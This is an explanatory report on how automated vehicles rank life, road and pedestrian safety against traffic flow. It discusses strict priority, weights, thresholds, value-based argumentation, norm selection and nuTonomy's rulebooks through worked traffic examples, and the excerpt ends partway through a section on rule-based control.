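# Ranking life, road safety, pedestrian safety and traffic flow for machine decisions

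## What it means to rank values for a machine

An automated vehicle drives itself for part or all of a trip. Its sensors detect the road and the people on it, and software called a planner chooses its path and speed. In short, repeated cycles, the planner compares several possible movements, selects one and carries out the first moment of it. To compare movements, the planner needs a measure of better and worse. A traffic signal needs one too, because people on foot often have to wait while cars have a green light. Both machines make decisions about values, which are anything a decision can serve or harm. A value ordering states which values outrank which.

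The four main values in this report are life, road safety, pedestrian safety and traffic flow. Life means the survival of everyone a decision affects, on or off the road. Road safety, also called traffic security, means protecting all road users from collisions. Pedestrian safety is the part of road safety that protects people on foot. Traffic flow is the movement of vehicles with little delay, and flow control means managing that movement, for instance by timing signals.

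These values conflict in everyday driving. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a crosswalk with limited visibility. An automated car can slow down in case pedestrians are there, which delays traffic, or keep its speed, which raises the risk of hitting someone. Human drivers decide case by case, from experience, but the maker of an automated car has to decide in advance for every vehicle that runs the software.

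### Values that overlap

The four values overlap. A car that hits a pedestrian harms pedestrian safety and road safety, and may also take a life. Traffic flow is tied to the others too, since a queue that blocks an ambulance endangers a patient who is nowhere near the road. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, partly about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. Two of them argued that staying behind could disturb traffic enough to create its own risk, and one of these two also said that a car aiming at zero risk might never move. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they show why describing a conflict as "safety against flow" can be too simple.

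*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) organizes overlapping values in a graph, with general values at the top, more specific ones below, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. In a graph for traffic, road safety would sit above pedestrian safety, which would sit above something measurable, such as the expected number of injuries at a crossing. A value may also have two parents; for example, a clear path for ambulances could sit under both life and traffic flow.

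In their scheme, the importance of a general value is an average of the importance of its parts, so it can never exceed that of its most important part. Pedestrian safety is part of road safety, so it makes little sense to rank the two as rivals. The comparison should be between parts, such as the safety of a pedestrian and that of a passenger thrown forward by hard braking. Because the values overlap, a planner that added up separate scores for life, road safety and pedestrian safety would count the same injured pedestrian up to three times.

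### Values and norms

A norm is a rule of conduct, such as keeping to one's lane, that exists to serve one or more values. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner examined 57 articles and found that many use the word "value" without defining it. Those that define it usually describe values as abstract principles that guide behaviour, while norms tend to mirror law or social convention.

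Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, illustrate why the difference between a norm and the value behind it matters, using a park with bollards at its entrance. The norm is to keep vehicles out, and the value behind it is the safety of people in the park. If someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards also keep the ambulance out, so perfect compliance with the norm harms the value it was meant to protect.

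*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes norms, which define which actions are permitted, required or prohibited, from a value system, which ranks outcomes. A machine that knows only the norms cannot tell when following one leads to a worse outcome, but a machine that also ranks values might. If it then breaks a norm for something it ranks higher, it has still done something prohibited and may face a penalty.

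### Total and partial orderings

An ordering is total if it ranks every pair of values and partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. In an example from AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), safety might always come before comfort, but the ranking of punctuality and saving energy may depend on the trip. Punctuality may matter more on the way to an important meeting and less on a leisure trip, and in some contexts neither value clearly outranks the other.

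A partial ordering can be more accurate than a complete one, since Bench-Capon and Modgil think morality itself may fix no more than a partial order. The car must still choose an action, though. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the AIhub article, works through a motorway trip on which lower emissions, shorter travel time and smooth traffic flow are all unranked. The car may trade them off as it judges best, as long as the trip is no more than 20% longer, a limit the driver has accepted. Once the car predicts with 85% confidence that it will exceed that limit, it asks the driver. The car and the driver therefore share the decisions that the ordering leaves open, and a car with no driver on board would need someone else to ask.

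### From an ordering to a choice

Even a total ordering of values is not enough to produce a decision. Ranking safety above traffic flow, for example, does not specify how much delay a tiny gain in safety is worth. There are three common ways to settle this.

Under strict priority, also known as lexicographic order, a lower value counts only between options that are equal on every higher value, just as the second letter affects dictionary order only between words with the same first letter. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024), a paper on optimising such orders, justifies using one in a car on the grounds that avoiding a collision is "incomparably more important" than obeying a traffic rule. A weight is a number that fixes how much of one value is worth giving up for a unit of another. The planner multiplies how badly an option does on each value by that value's weight, adds the results and chooses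 the option with the lowest total. A threshold is a level of risk that no option may exceed, and the planner uses other values to choose among the options that stay within it.

The three can give different results for the same street. Suppose a car is approaching a crossing hidden by a parked van, and its planner has three options. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Option | Injury risk | Delay | Cost at 50 million seconds per injury |
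|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 in a million | 0 seconds | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Slow down | 1 in a million | 4 seconds | 50 + 4 = 54 |
| Stop and look | 0.9 in a million | 30 seconds | 45 + 30 = 75 |

With strict priority for safety, the car stops, because stopping has the lowest injury risk, 0.9 in a million. It would stop even if that caused an hour's delay. With a weight of 50 million seconds per injury, which treats one injury as equal to about 19 months of delay, the car slows down, because that gives the lowest total of delay and weighted risk. A risk threshold of 1.5 in a million rules out continuing, and the car slows down because that causes less delay than stopping.

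The car slows down at any weight between 4 million seconds per injury (about 46 days) and 260 million (a little over eight years), a sixty-five-fold range. The best option is to continue below that range and to stop above it. A designer could therefore be quite unsure about the right weight and still be sure that the car should slow down. But the range depends on the risk estimates. If stopping cut the risk to 0.5 in a million, the upper boundary would fall to 52 million, barely above the weight in the table.

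The decision also depends on whose delay counts. The table includes only the car's own delay, but traffic flow concerns everyone on the road. If twelve cars behind it are held up for just as long, the total penalty for slowing down is 50 + 13 × 4 = 102. The penalty for continuing is still 100, so the car now drives on, because small delays to many people outweigh one pedestrian's risk. *Lexicographic Descent* notes that an ordinary weighted sum permits trade-offs across priorities. Under strict priority or the threshold, the length of the queue makes no difference in this example.

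Thresholds also have a weakness, because they ignore differences in risk among the options that pass. If continuing carried a risk of 1.4 in a million, it would pass and the car would continue, even though a four-second delay would meaningfully reduce the pedestrian's risk. If the designer set the threshold at 0.8 in a million, no option would pass and the planner would need another rule.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers the scoring formulas used to train driving software by trial and error, reports similar problems with all three methods. Designers have little guidance in choosing weights. A strict order needs no weights but cannot handle two equally important goals, and thresholds need tuning by hand.

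Actual designs often mix the methods. Sifakis suggests that safety might have the highest priority, with comfort and efficiency weighted beneath it to suit the passenger. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that uses all three methods. It first rejects every path above a maximum acceptable risk. For each remaining path, it adds up weighted terms for risk, travel time and comfort, then picks the path with the lowest total. If no path passes, it drops travel time and comfort and minimises the risk term alone. At the hidden crossing, with the 1.5 threshold and the weight from the table, such a planner would slow down even with twelve cars behind it, because the threshold rules out continuing before the planner weighs the delay to the queue.

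Someone still has to decide whose risk a planner like this adds up, and from whose point of view. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger and colleagues estimate risk only from the automated car's viewpoint. A cyclist who has not noticed the car faces a different risk from the one the car calculates. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a planner that minimised risk from the car's own viewpoint with one that averaged the car's viewpoint and everyone else's. The averaging planner lowered the risk score of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The researchers set by hand how uncertain the other road users were about the car, so the percentages may not carry over to real streets. Both planners trade risk against progress and differ only in whose view of the risk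 they count, so a rule of "safety first" does not settle which one to use.

### Who sets the order, where it holds and what justifies it

For any method, we can ask who sets the ranking or the numbers it uses, whether they hold in all situations, and what justifies them. These questions are separate, though easily confused. A regulator may have full authority to set the order and still choose a bad one, and an order that makes sense on a motorway may be a poor one outside a school.

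At present, the vehicle's designer mostly sets these weights and thresholds, according to Tolksdorf and colleagues. The driver may also have a say, as with the 20% tolerance on the motorway. Public authorities have a say too, and did long before automated cars existed. Geisslinger and colleagues read an urban speed limit as an implicit decision about how much risk to accept for the sake of values such as traffic flow. Nobody had to express the accepted risk as a number, but a planner with an explicit weight or threshold needs one, and outsiders can ask to see it and argue about it.

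Human drivers provide some evidence on whether one order of values can hold everywhere. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) used drone recordings of traffic to infer how drivers balance safety against progress. It modelled the balance both with weights and with a threshold, below which only safety counts and above which only progress does. Weights could explain every choice in the data, but that is a weak test of a method flexible enough to fit anything. A better test was predicting choices held back from the analysis, and here the threshold did better at crosswalks, while weights did better at intersections and roundabouts. The weights also shifted with speed, and where the difference was significant, faster drivers put less weight on safety. The crosswalk set was small, at 288 encounters against 1,667 at the intersection and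 2,441 at the roundabout, but it still looks unlikely that people drive by one fixed formula.

People vary their priorities, but that doesn't mean a machine should, least of all by giving safety less weight as it speeds up. The expert interviews suggest a different reason for flexibility, which is that people can agree on the top priority and still disagree about what it requires. Nearly all the experts put safety first, but one cited it as a reason to stay behind the cyclist and another as a reason to overtake. Suryana and colleagues conclude that fixed hierarchies are hard to build into automated vehicles. Morgan and Wyner, looking across the wider literature, leave open whether a machine's preferences should stay constant at all.

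Justification is the hardest of the three, and philosophers dispute whether any gain in safety, however small, should outrank any delay. Bench-Capon and Modgil take a more practical approach and look for the order that already prevails in a society. Court decisions often depend on a preference between values, and so do fables and parables, which people tell to recommend one. This would give a machine an order that the people around it are likely to accept. It is less clear whether acceptance amounts to justification, and Bench-Capon and Modgil note that courts sometimes abandon precedent because values have changed.

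Their method may also produce several rankings that fit the evidence equally well. They warn that choosing one of them for every machine would impose the designer's view of morality, and some diversity may be welcome. On the road, however, that diversity would make automated cars harder to predict, and several of the experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed stressed that other people must be able to predict what an automated car will do.

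## When a driver at a blocked lane should break a traffic rule

A van has broken down in the left-hand lane of a two-way street in Britain. A driver behind it can wait, or break the rule to keep left by passing on the right. *When and How to Violate Norms* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2016) uses a scene like this to work out when a machine should break a rule, and their longer 2017 paper repeats it. Real traffic law makes exceptions for obstacles, but Bench-Capon and Modgil set these aside because no list of exceptions can cover every case. They count any departure from the main rule as a violation.

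They reject two common ways of making software follow rules. One is to remove the forbidden action, as the bollards at the park entrance do in an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A designer can prove that such a system never reaches the unwanted state, but the proof covers only the situations in the designer's model, which did not include a heart attack in the park. A later section covers robotaxis that obstruct real ambulances, which raise the same problem. The other way is to leave the action available and punish it, but the threat of punishment also discourages violations that would do good.

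Bench-Capon and Modgil want the machine to reason from the values behind the rule. They follow the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought sensible people work through a hard case carefully, keep the answer as a simple principle, and return to careful thinking when the principle does not fit a new case.

### From labelled steps to a decision

Their model describes the world as a set of states, each a short list of facts about the scene. A joint action is what everyone involved does at the same moment, whether or not they coordinate, and it takes the scene from one state to the next. Joint actions are necessary because no driver controls the outcome alone.

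Each step between states has a label for every value, which is + if the step promotes the value, − if it demotes it, and = if it makes no difference. The function δ(q, q′, v) gives the label for value v on the step from state q to state q′. This structure is called an action-based alternating transition system with values.

A plus label gives an argument for an action, and a minus label gives an argument against it. Some arguments concern the next step, when an action may put something valuable at risk. Other arguments can attack these by disputing the facts, the predicted result or the effect on the value, or by recommending an incompatible action.

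In the standard theory of argumentation, which P. M. Dung set out in 1995, any attack counts against its target. Value-based argumentation labels each argument with the value it appeals to, and an attack succeeds only if the audience ranks the attacking argument's value at least as high as the target's. An "audience" here is an ordering of values. The term comes from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument's strength depends on the people it addresses.

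Two arguments conflict at the blocked lane: "pass the van, to make progress" and "do not pass, because an oncoming car may hit you". The argument whose value the driver ranks higher defeats the other and is unaffected by it, so if the driver ranks safety above progress, the argument against passing wins. As long as no arguments that share a single value attack each other in a circle, each audience, meaning each ranking of the values, has exactly one set of acceptable arguments.

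That guarantee assumes the audience has ranked the values. If the ordering is partial and leaves two values unranked, neither is "at least as high" as the other, so the condition, taken literally, makes both attacks fail. Both arguments then stand, which gives the driver good reasons both to pass and to wait and does not decide between them.

### Twenty-five joint actions

Four digits describe the state of the road. The first is 0 if the lane is clear, 1 if a slow obstacle is moving along it, and 2 if a stationary obstacle blocks it. The second is 0 if there is no oncoming traffic, 1 if an oncoming vehicle can stop safely, and 2 if it cannot. The third is 0 if the driver's own car can stop safely and 1 if it cannot. The fourth changes from 0 to 1 after a collision. In state 2100, therefore, a stationary obstacle blocks the lane, the oncoming vehicle and the driver's car can both stop safely,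 and there has been no collision.

Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 joint actions, numbered J1 to J25. Five values are at stake: the driver's own progress and safety, the oncoming driver's progress and safety, and the safety of pedestrians.

| Driver's action | Oncoming driver's action | Joint actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | Any | J1–J10 | Driver hits the obstacle and loses own progress and safety |
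| Stop | Any | J11–J15 | Driver loses own progress, keeps own safety |
| Change lane | Continue or slow down | J16, J17 | Head-on collision; both lose progress and safety |
| Change lane | Stop | J18 | Oncoming driver loses progress |
| Change lane | Change lane | J19 | Oncoming driver loses progress and safety |
| Change lane | Mount the pavement | J20 | Possible harm to pedestrians |
| Mount the pavement | Any | J21–J25 | Danger to an unknown number of pedestrians |

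The driver obeys the keep-left rule in the first fifteen joint actions and loses progress in all of them. The rule is meant to prevent collisions and so promote both progress and safety, but here a driver who obeys it loses at least one of the two. Obeying it does let the oncoming driver continue undisturbed.

A driver who ranks all three kinds of safety above both kinds of progress will stop and wait. Continuing or slowing down would end in a collision with the van. Changing lane would help the driver's own progress, but it could cause a head-on collision, which would endanger both drivers. Safety ranks higher, so this objection succeeds. The objection to mounting the pavement, that it endangers pedestrians, succeeds for the same reason. The only objection to stopping is the lost progress, and that objection fails because progress ranks below safety.

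A driver who puts their own progress above everything can dismiss every objection based on safety, but not the objection that a head-on collision would also end their progress. This objection succeeds because it rests on the same value as the argument for passing, and no ranking of values can settle a dispute within one value. To answer it, the driver needs a belief about what the oncoming car will do. Bench-Capon and Modgil have the driver assume that the other driver is probably less reckless and will stop. With that assumption, the driver changes lane and hopes for J18.

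A driver who does not trust the oncoming car can also get past by driving over the pavement. If the driver ranks pedestrians' safety above their own progress, they can only change lanes; otherwise, they can use the pavement too. "Progress first" is therefore too vague to describe an ordering of five values.

Bench-Capon and Modgil call the driver who changes lane here reckless, and expect most people to obey the rule. A moral test they take from earlier work by Atkinson and Bench-Capon supports their view. It forbids ranking a minor value of one's own above someone else's more important value, and the driver who changes lane risks the other driver's safety to save time. Even J18, the best outcome, only moves the delay from one car to the other, so someone who cared equally about both drivers' progress would have little reason to want it.

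Without the oncoming car, the state is 2000, and changing lane no longer harms any of the values. Stopping still holds up progress, continuing or slowing down still means hitting the van, and the pavement may still have people on it. Changing lane is at least as good as every alternative on every value, and better on at least one, so the driver should break the rule by changing lane under any ordering of the values, including the one that puts safety first. Changing lane is better than using the pavement however unlikely pedestrians are, because using the pavement adds a risk and gains nothing.

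The ranking makes no difference in this last case, since a driver with no ranking would reach the same answer. The answer depends on whether the road really is empty. If there is an oncoming car that cannot stop (state 2200), J18 is impossible, and the driver gets past only if the other car swerves into the blocked lane or onto the pavement. Even a driver who puts progress first should then wait. At a bend or behind a tall van, getting the second digit of the state wrong could do more harm than ranking the values poorly.

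### Labels without amounts or probabilities

The labels don't show how serious or how likely each result is. A scratched door and a fatal crash both count as a minus for safety, just as delays of ten seconds and an hour both count as a minus for progress.

This matters at the crossing hidden by a parked van in the previous section, where all three options carried some risk of injury, from 0.9 to 2 in a million. All three get a minus if any risk earns one, and none does if only probable harm counts. In both cases the options tie on safety, so the car is left to choose by progress and drives on at full speed, which is the most dangerous option. A designer could avoid this by giving a minus only to risks above, say, 1.5 in a million, but that would be setting a threshold. Slowing down and stopping would still tie, because a delay of four seconds gets the same label as one of thirty.

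Bench-Capon and Modgil acknowledge that it might be desirable to record how far an action promotes a value, and that a step with several labels really calls for comparing sets of values. For simplicity, they compare only the most preferred value on each side. They add that researchers have not agreed on a better method and that the general principle does not depend on finding one.

They offer two remedies for uncertainty about the other driver. The machine can reason about the situation, for instance that nobody is on the pavement at this time of night, or it can calculate an expected value. That calculation needs the weights that the labels made unnecessary. Suppose that waiting takes ten seconds, that a head-on collision injures one person, and that an injury counts as 50 million seconds, as in the earlier example. Passing is worthwhile only if the chance of the oncoming car failing to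 stop is below 1 in 5 million. Nobody can be that sure that a stranger will stop, so the calculation also favours waiting, even without giving safety strict priority.

A footnote in the 2016 paper argues that replacing values with utility would assume, impractically, that machines work out the consequences for everyone from a "view from the angels". This objection is fair for people and for software that has to act in many parts of life. It is weaker for a car, because the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built already estimates the risk of every path it considers, so the difficulty there is mainly in choosing the weights. The 2017 paper is more open to numbers and allows that a complete model may need to combine reasoning about values with reasoning about utility.

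*Practical reasoning using values* (Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues, 2019) keeps to the qualitative approach, using a partially ordered hierarchy to resolve conflicts between values that have no common scale. Its example is water policy in a farming region, where farmers' income, workers' pay and water quality are each rated as satisfactory or not. Someone still has to set a difficult number, but does so when describing the state, by deciding how clean water must be to count as satisfactory.

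### Finding an acceptable ordering

Bench-Capon and Modgil think morality rules out some orderings of values but need not leave only one, so they turn to court decisions and stories. Several methods extract an ordering from past cases. AGATHA, a program Chorley and Bench-Capon described in 2005, builds a theory of which values outrank which to explain a set of past cases, then keeps revising it to explain more of them. Another method starts from the arguments a court accepted and searches for orderings under which all of them would be accepted.

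Such methods can leave much undecided, as two invented judgments show. Suppose a court fined one driver for passing a van when a car was oncoming, and another for driving along the pavement to get round a queue. If the fines are read as value preferences, they rank the oncoming driver's safety and pedestrians' safety above the offender's own progress. Five values can be ranked in 120 strict orders, and 40 of them fit both judgments. Under all 40, the driver must wait in state 2100.

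The 40 orderings lead to different choices in state 2110, where the driver's own car cannot stop and will hit the van, swerve in front of the oncoming car or mount the pavement. Half of them rank the oncoming driver's safety above that of pedestrians, and half rank it below. The court record would therefore settle the easy case, but the designer would still have to decide this harder one. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that diversity lets machines take on different social roles, but this is hard to accept as a reason for two cars of the same model to swerve in different directions.

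Court decisions can also reflect an order of values that later generations reject. The 2016 paper mentions that the law has often refused to accept necessity as a defence, and that Victorian England transported people for stealing food. It also quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that taking what one urgently needs to survive is not theft. A machine that had learned from the Victorian courts would have ranked property above life. Bench-Capon and Modgil assume only that the moral order is compatible with the legal one, and this example casts doubt even on that.

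In Aesop's fable, the grasshopper sings all summer, and when winter comes the ant refuses to feed it. In the parable of the prodigal son, a father takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance. Both stories fit the same transition system, but in the same state the ant refuses help for the sake of justice and the father gives it for the sake of mercy. Bench-Capon and Modgil reconcile the two by pointing out that the son repents, so a society might oblige people to help once and let them refuse afterwards. Representing this rule requires adding facts about past behaviour to the model's states, and someone must decide which facts matter before a machine can learn an ordering of values from stories.

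Bench-Capon and Modgil do not want machines to learn the norms from data. A norm found by data mining gets its authority from the number of cases that support it. This suits general rules but works badly for exceptions, because in law a single judgment from the right court can create one. The argument is convincing for the ambulance in the park, but less so for their own road example. They say drivers cross to the other side on every journey, so there would be plenty of data. A stronger objection may be that the data would include drivers who crossed when they should have waited. A later section, on traffic signals, looks at learning values from people's choices.

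They also leave to future work how to derive orderings, how to measure how much an action promotes a value, and how to apply an ordering to situations unlike those it came from. The 2016 paper treats software agents as proxies for humans, whose values they adopt. It is not obvious which human the car at the blocked lane would represent, since it may carry one person, belong to a company and endanger a third party.

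### Choosing the rules in advance

A designer who cannot trust a machine to break rules well could try to give it rules that rarely need breaking. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) describes how to select a set of norms in advance, using a ranking of values. The designer lists candidate norms, marks which of them are incompatible or redundant, states which values each one promotes, and ranks the values. The ranking may contain ties but must compare every pair of values.

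The method first ranks the norms by the values they promote. It then prefers the set with more norms in the top rank, and compares lower ranks only to break ties. This applies strict priority to rules instead of actions. The machines must follow the best set that has no conflicts or redundancy.

Their example is an airport border with seven candidate norms. One lets everybody cross freely and promotes free movement. The other six promote safety. Three of them require an identity card, a passport and a security check respectively, and the other three require a customs form from everyone, from foreigners or from local travellers. Free crossing is incompatible with all six. If free movement ranks first, the method selects free crossing alone. If safety ranks first or the two values are tied, it selects one of the two identity-document norms, the security check and the customs form for everyone.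 In a tie, it selects these only because three norms outnumber one.

An earlier version by the same researchers gave free movement two points and safety one. Three safety norms together therefore outscored free crossing by three points to two, even though safety ranked lower, much as twelve delayed cars outweighed one pedestrian's risk in the previous section. The new version gives free crossing seven points and each safety norm one. The six safety norms total only six points, so the weights reproduce strict priority exactly, and ordinary optimisation software can find the answer without ranking all 128 possible sets.

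This approach could work well for the van on an empty road. If a designer adds the norm "cross the centre line to pass a stationary obstacle when the oncoming lane is clear", crossing the line becomes permitted, and the car no longer needs to judge whether to disobey. But someone has to think of the exception first, so the objection to the bollards applies here too.

The labels are also a problem here, because Serramia and colleagues require that two incompatible norms have no value in common. "Never cross the line" and "cross when it is clear" are incompatible, yet people defend both on grounds of safety. The designer would have to deny that one of them promotes safety, and that denial could decide the result before the ranking is applied.

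### Fixing a hierarchy for stated conditions

The motorway trip in the previous section, with its 20% limit on extra travel time, is an example of what Rakow and colleagues call a value-aligned operational design domain. An ordinary operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type and time of day, in which engineers consider an automated system safe to operate. Rakow and colleagues add a full or partial hierarchy of goals that the car is allowed to apply on its own within those conditions. They also name an authority that takes over outside those conditions.

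On the motorway, the car may enter the domain only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. While in the domain, it must stay in normal traffic, keep to its destination and have no plan to leave the motorway within 30 seconds. When it is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it leaves the domain and then transfers control. The gap between 60 and 30 seconds presumably stops the car from repeatedly entering and leaving the domain.

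They also use a formal definition of conflict that fits the blocked lane closely. An agent is in conflict when, given what it believes, none of its options clearly outperforms the others. On the empty road, changing lane outperforms the other options, so there is no conflict and no decision to hand over, but an oncoming car creates a conflict. A designer could therefore let the car cross the line by itself in state 2000 and require it to wait, or to ask someone, as soon as it detects oncoming traffic.

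Their approach also suggests ways to remove a conflict without ranking values. Better sensors or messages between vehicles can correct a false belief, a new signal can add an option, and a looser schedule can relax a goal. If the oncoming driver reliably signals that they will stop, state 2100 becomes much less dangerous.

Handing over takes time, and the car has none in state 2110. In Rakow and colleagues' design, the car therefore estimates the last moment at which an answer would still help and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none arrives. But the fallback has to send the car somewhere, so its designer still has to decide whose safety comes first. Rakow and colleagues don't define when a machine has failed morally, and they leave open what it means to follow a hierarchy over time. One suggestion is a quota, such as giving environmental concerns priority over efficiency for more than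 half the distance.

Both alternatives make the car easier to predict and check than Bench-Capon and Modgil's proposal does, because people can inspect the rules or boundaries beforehand. That seems a good reason to prefer them in situations that designers can foresee, including most encounters with a stationary van. They help less in unforeseen situations, where Serramia and colleagues' car would still follow its rules and Rakow and colleagues' car would depend on somebody answering in time.

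### What experts expect behind a cyclist

Suryana and colleagues interviewed people who work on automated vehicles about a similar scene. They contacted 35 experts through their own networks and referrals, and 18 agreed to take part, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. All but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. In the online interviews, each participant read through the questions at their own pace while the researcher mostly listened.

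They watched a video of an automated car on a commute. The passenger has an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its speed. Ahead is a cyclist travelling half as fast. The opposite lane is empty at that moment, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in view. In Bench-Capon and Modgil's notation this is state 1000, though the second digit is uncertain. The scenario also needs a sixth value, the cyclist's safety.

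The experts were mainly asked what the people on the road would do next, though some also said what the car should do. Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited the law and the risk of a collision. Of those who expected overtaking, five thought the human driver would take the wheel to do it, so the disagreement was partly about who would be driving. Even if an automated car never crosses the line itself, an impatient human might take control and cross it.

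Only one expert, the only participant with a background in the legal side of automated vehicles, said that the car *should* stay behind the cyclist. The paper cites six others in favour of overtaking, although it elsewhere describes one of them as an advocate of strict rule-following. Their reasons included disrupted traffic, higher emissions, frustrated passengers and the stress for a cyclist with a car close behind. They generally accepted that overtaking might break the law but thought that safety and traffic flow could justify it. The researchers did not ask everyone for a recommendation, so these counts do not show how opinion was divided across all participants. The answers still suggest that many specialists regard obedience to traffic law as conditional, though a larger group of lawyers or regulators might well have answered differently.

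One British expert said there was no violation to justify, because UK law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. UK lawmakers had already written the exception into the rule, as they should under Serramia and colleagues' approach. The same manoeuvre, with the same values at stake, can be lawful in one country and at best a justified violation in another.

The delay may be smaller than the passenger fears. At half speed, each minute behind the cyclist adds half a minute to the trip. With the 20% tolerance from Rakow and colleagues' motorway example, a 20-minute trip could take four minutes longer, so the car could follow the cyclist for eight minutes before the delay exceeded that tolerance. The car would ask the driver sooner if it predicted a longer wait. Five of the experts have already said what they expect the driver to do.

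## Driving rules listed in order of priority

Bench-Capon and Modgil's labels show whether an action helps or harms a value, but not by how much. Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company within the parts supplier Aptiv, instead used a numerical score for how badly a car breaks each driving rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) calls a set of these rules, listed in order of priority, a rulebook. Some rules are norms, such as keeping to the lane, and others express values directly, such as comfort or progress towards the destination. nuTonomy's cars used rulebooks, although the examples in the paper are simplified.

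### Scoring a violation

Censi and colleagues rank trajectories, where a trajectory is one way the car and everyone else on the road could move over the next moments. A rule is a function r that gives each trajectory x a number r(x), which is 0 if the trajectory complies fully and grows as the violation gets worse.

The choice of scoring function matters most when a car has to break the rule. Suppose a speed limit of 45 km/h scores 0 if the car stays below it and 1 otherwise. If the car exceeds the limit to get clear of danger, slowing down again will not improve its score, which stays at 1. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the highest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible.

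These formulas contain ethical judgements that the designer makes before ranking any rules. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so if the score adds up the energy over everyone struck, hitting one person at 40 km/h counts about the same as hitting four people at 20 km/h.

### From ranked rules to ranked trajectories

In a rulebook, one rule can rank above another, or two rules can be ranked equally or left unranked relative to each other. This ranking determines how trajectories compare. Trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule. In symbols, where higher scores are worse, x ≲ y if every rule r with r(x) > r(y) has a rule r′ above it with r′(x) < r′(y). When all the rules are ranked one after another from most to least important, this is strict priority.

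Censi and colleagues apply the definition to a car with a stationary obstacle in its lane. They consider four trajectories and score a violation as 1.

| Trajectory | Obstacle blocks the way | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them, with neither above the other. Trajectory a is worse than the other three because it does not get past the obstacle. Trajectories c and d differ only in length, so c is better. Trajectories b and c cannot be ranked against each other because b is better on lane keeping and c is better on clearance.

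A car on the road has to choose, so its developers must rank the two middle rules, lane keeping and clearance. Option b is best if lane keeping comes first, and c is best if clearance does. nuTonomy tried both orders with the planner of its Renault Zoe test car. With lane keeping first, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle. With clearance first, it crossed the line.

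Another experiment shows how much the ranking of the top rules can matter. The planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead and were approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook had one collision rule, scored by impact speed, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The engineers then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding collisions caused by others. With this change, the car stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle driving the wrong way.

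The second rulebook thus puts avoiding blame above reducing the force of a crash. A manufacturer has an obvious interest in that order, which the people in the two vehicles may not share. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. They want national or global regulation to set those priorities after a public debate, and would leave the rest to each manufacturer.

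### Adapting a rulebook to one country

Traffic laws in different countries have much in common, so Censi and colleagues propose a shared base rulebook that each country or manufacturer then refines. They allow three operations:

- **Priority refinement** ranks two rules that the base rulebook left unranked, as with lane keeping and clearance above.
- **Aggregation** merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding their scores with positive weights.
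- **Augmentation** adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

If the base rulebook ranks one trajectory strictly above another, every version refined by these operations provably does too. A regulator could therefore fix a few priorities and know that later additions won't change them.

The guarantee holds only if new rules go at the bottom of the priority order. If a country put an absolute ban on crossing the lane line at the top, trajectory a, which never gets past the obstacle, would rank above c, reversing their order under the base rulebook. A country with an important rule of its own would have to get it into the base rulebook or give up the guarantee.

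Aggregation also brings back weights, which strict priority was supposed to avoid. In one of nuTonomy's tests, a car had to change lanes around a stationary vehicle shortly before an intersection. One rule discouraged changing lanes close to the intersection and another discouraged sharp turns. The two rules had equal rank, so the engineers added them, and the planned path depended on the weight they gave the second.

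nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Because 200 rules make 19,900 pairs to rank, they propose sorting the rules into about a dozen priority groups, which leaves 66 pairs of groups. Their illustrative list for a driverless taxi has human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom. They consider every priority except human safety open to discussion.

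### Comparing three trajectories step by step

In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues at Boston University and the automated-driving company Motional sort all rules into classes and rank the classes from highest to lowest priority. Rules in the same class have equal priority, so no pair of rules is left unranked.

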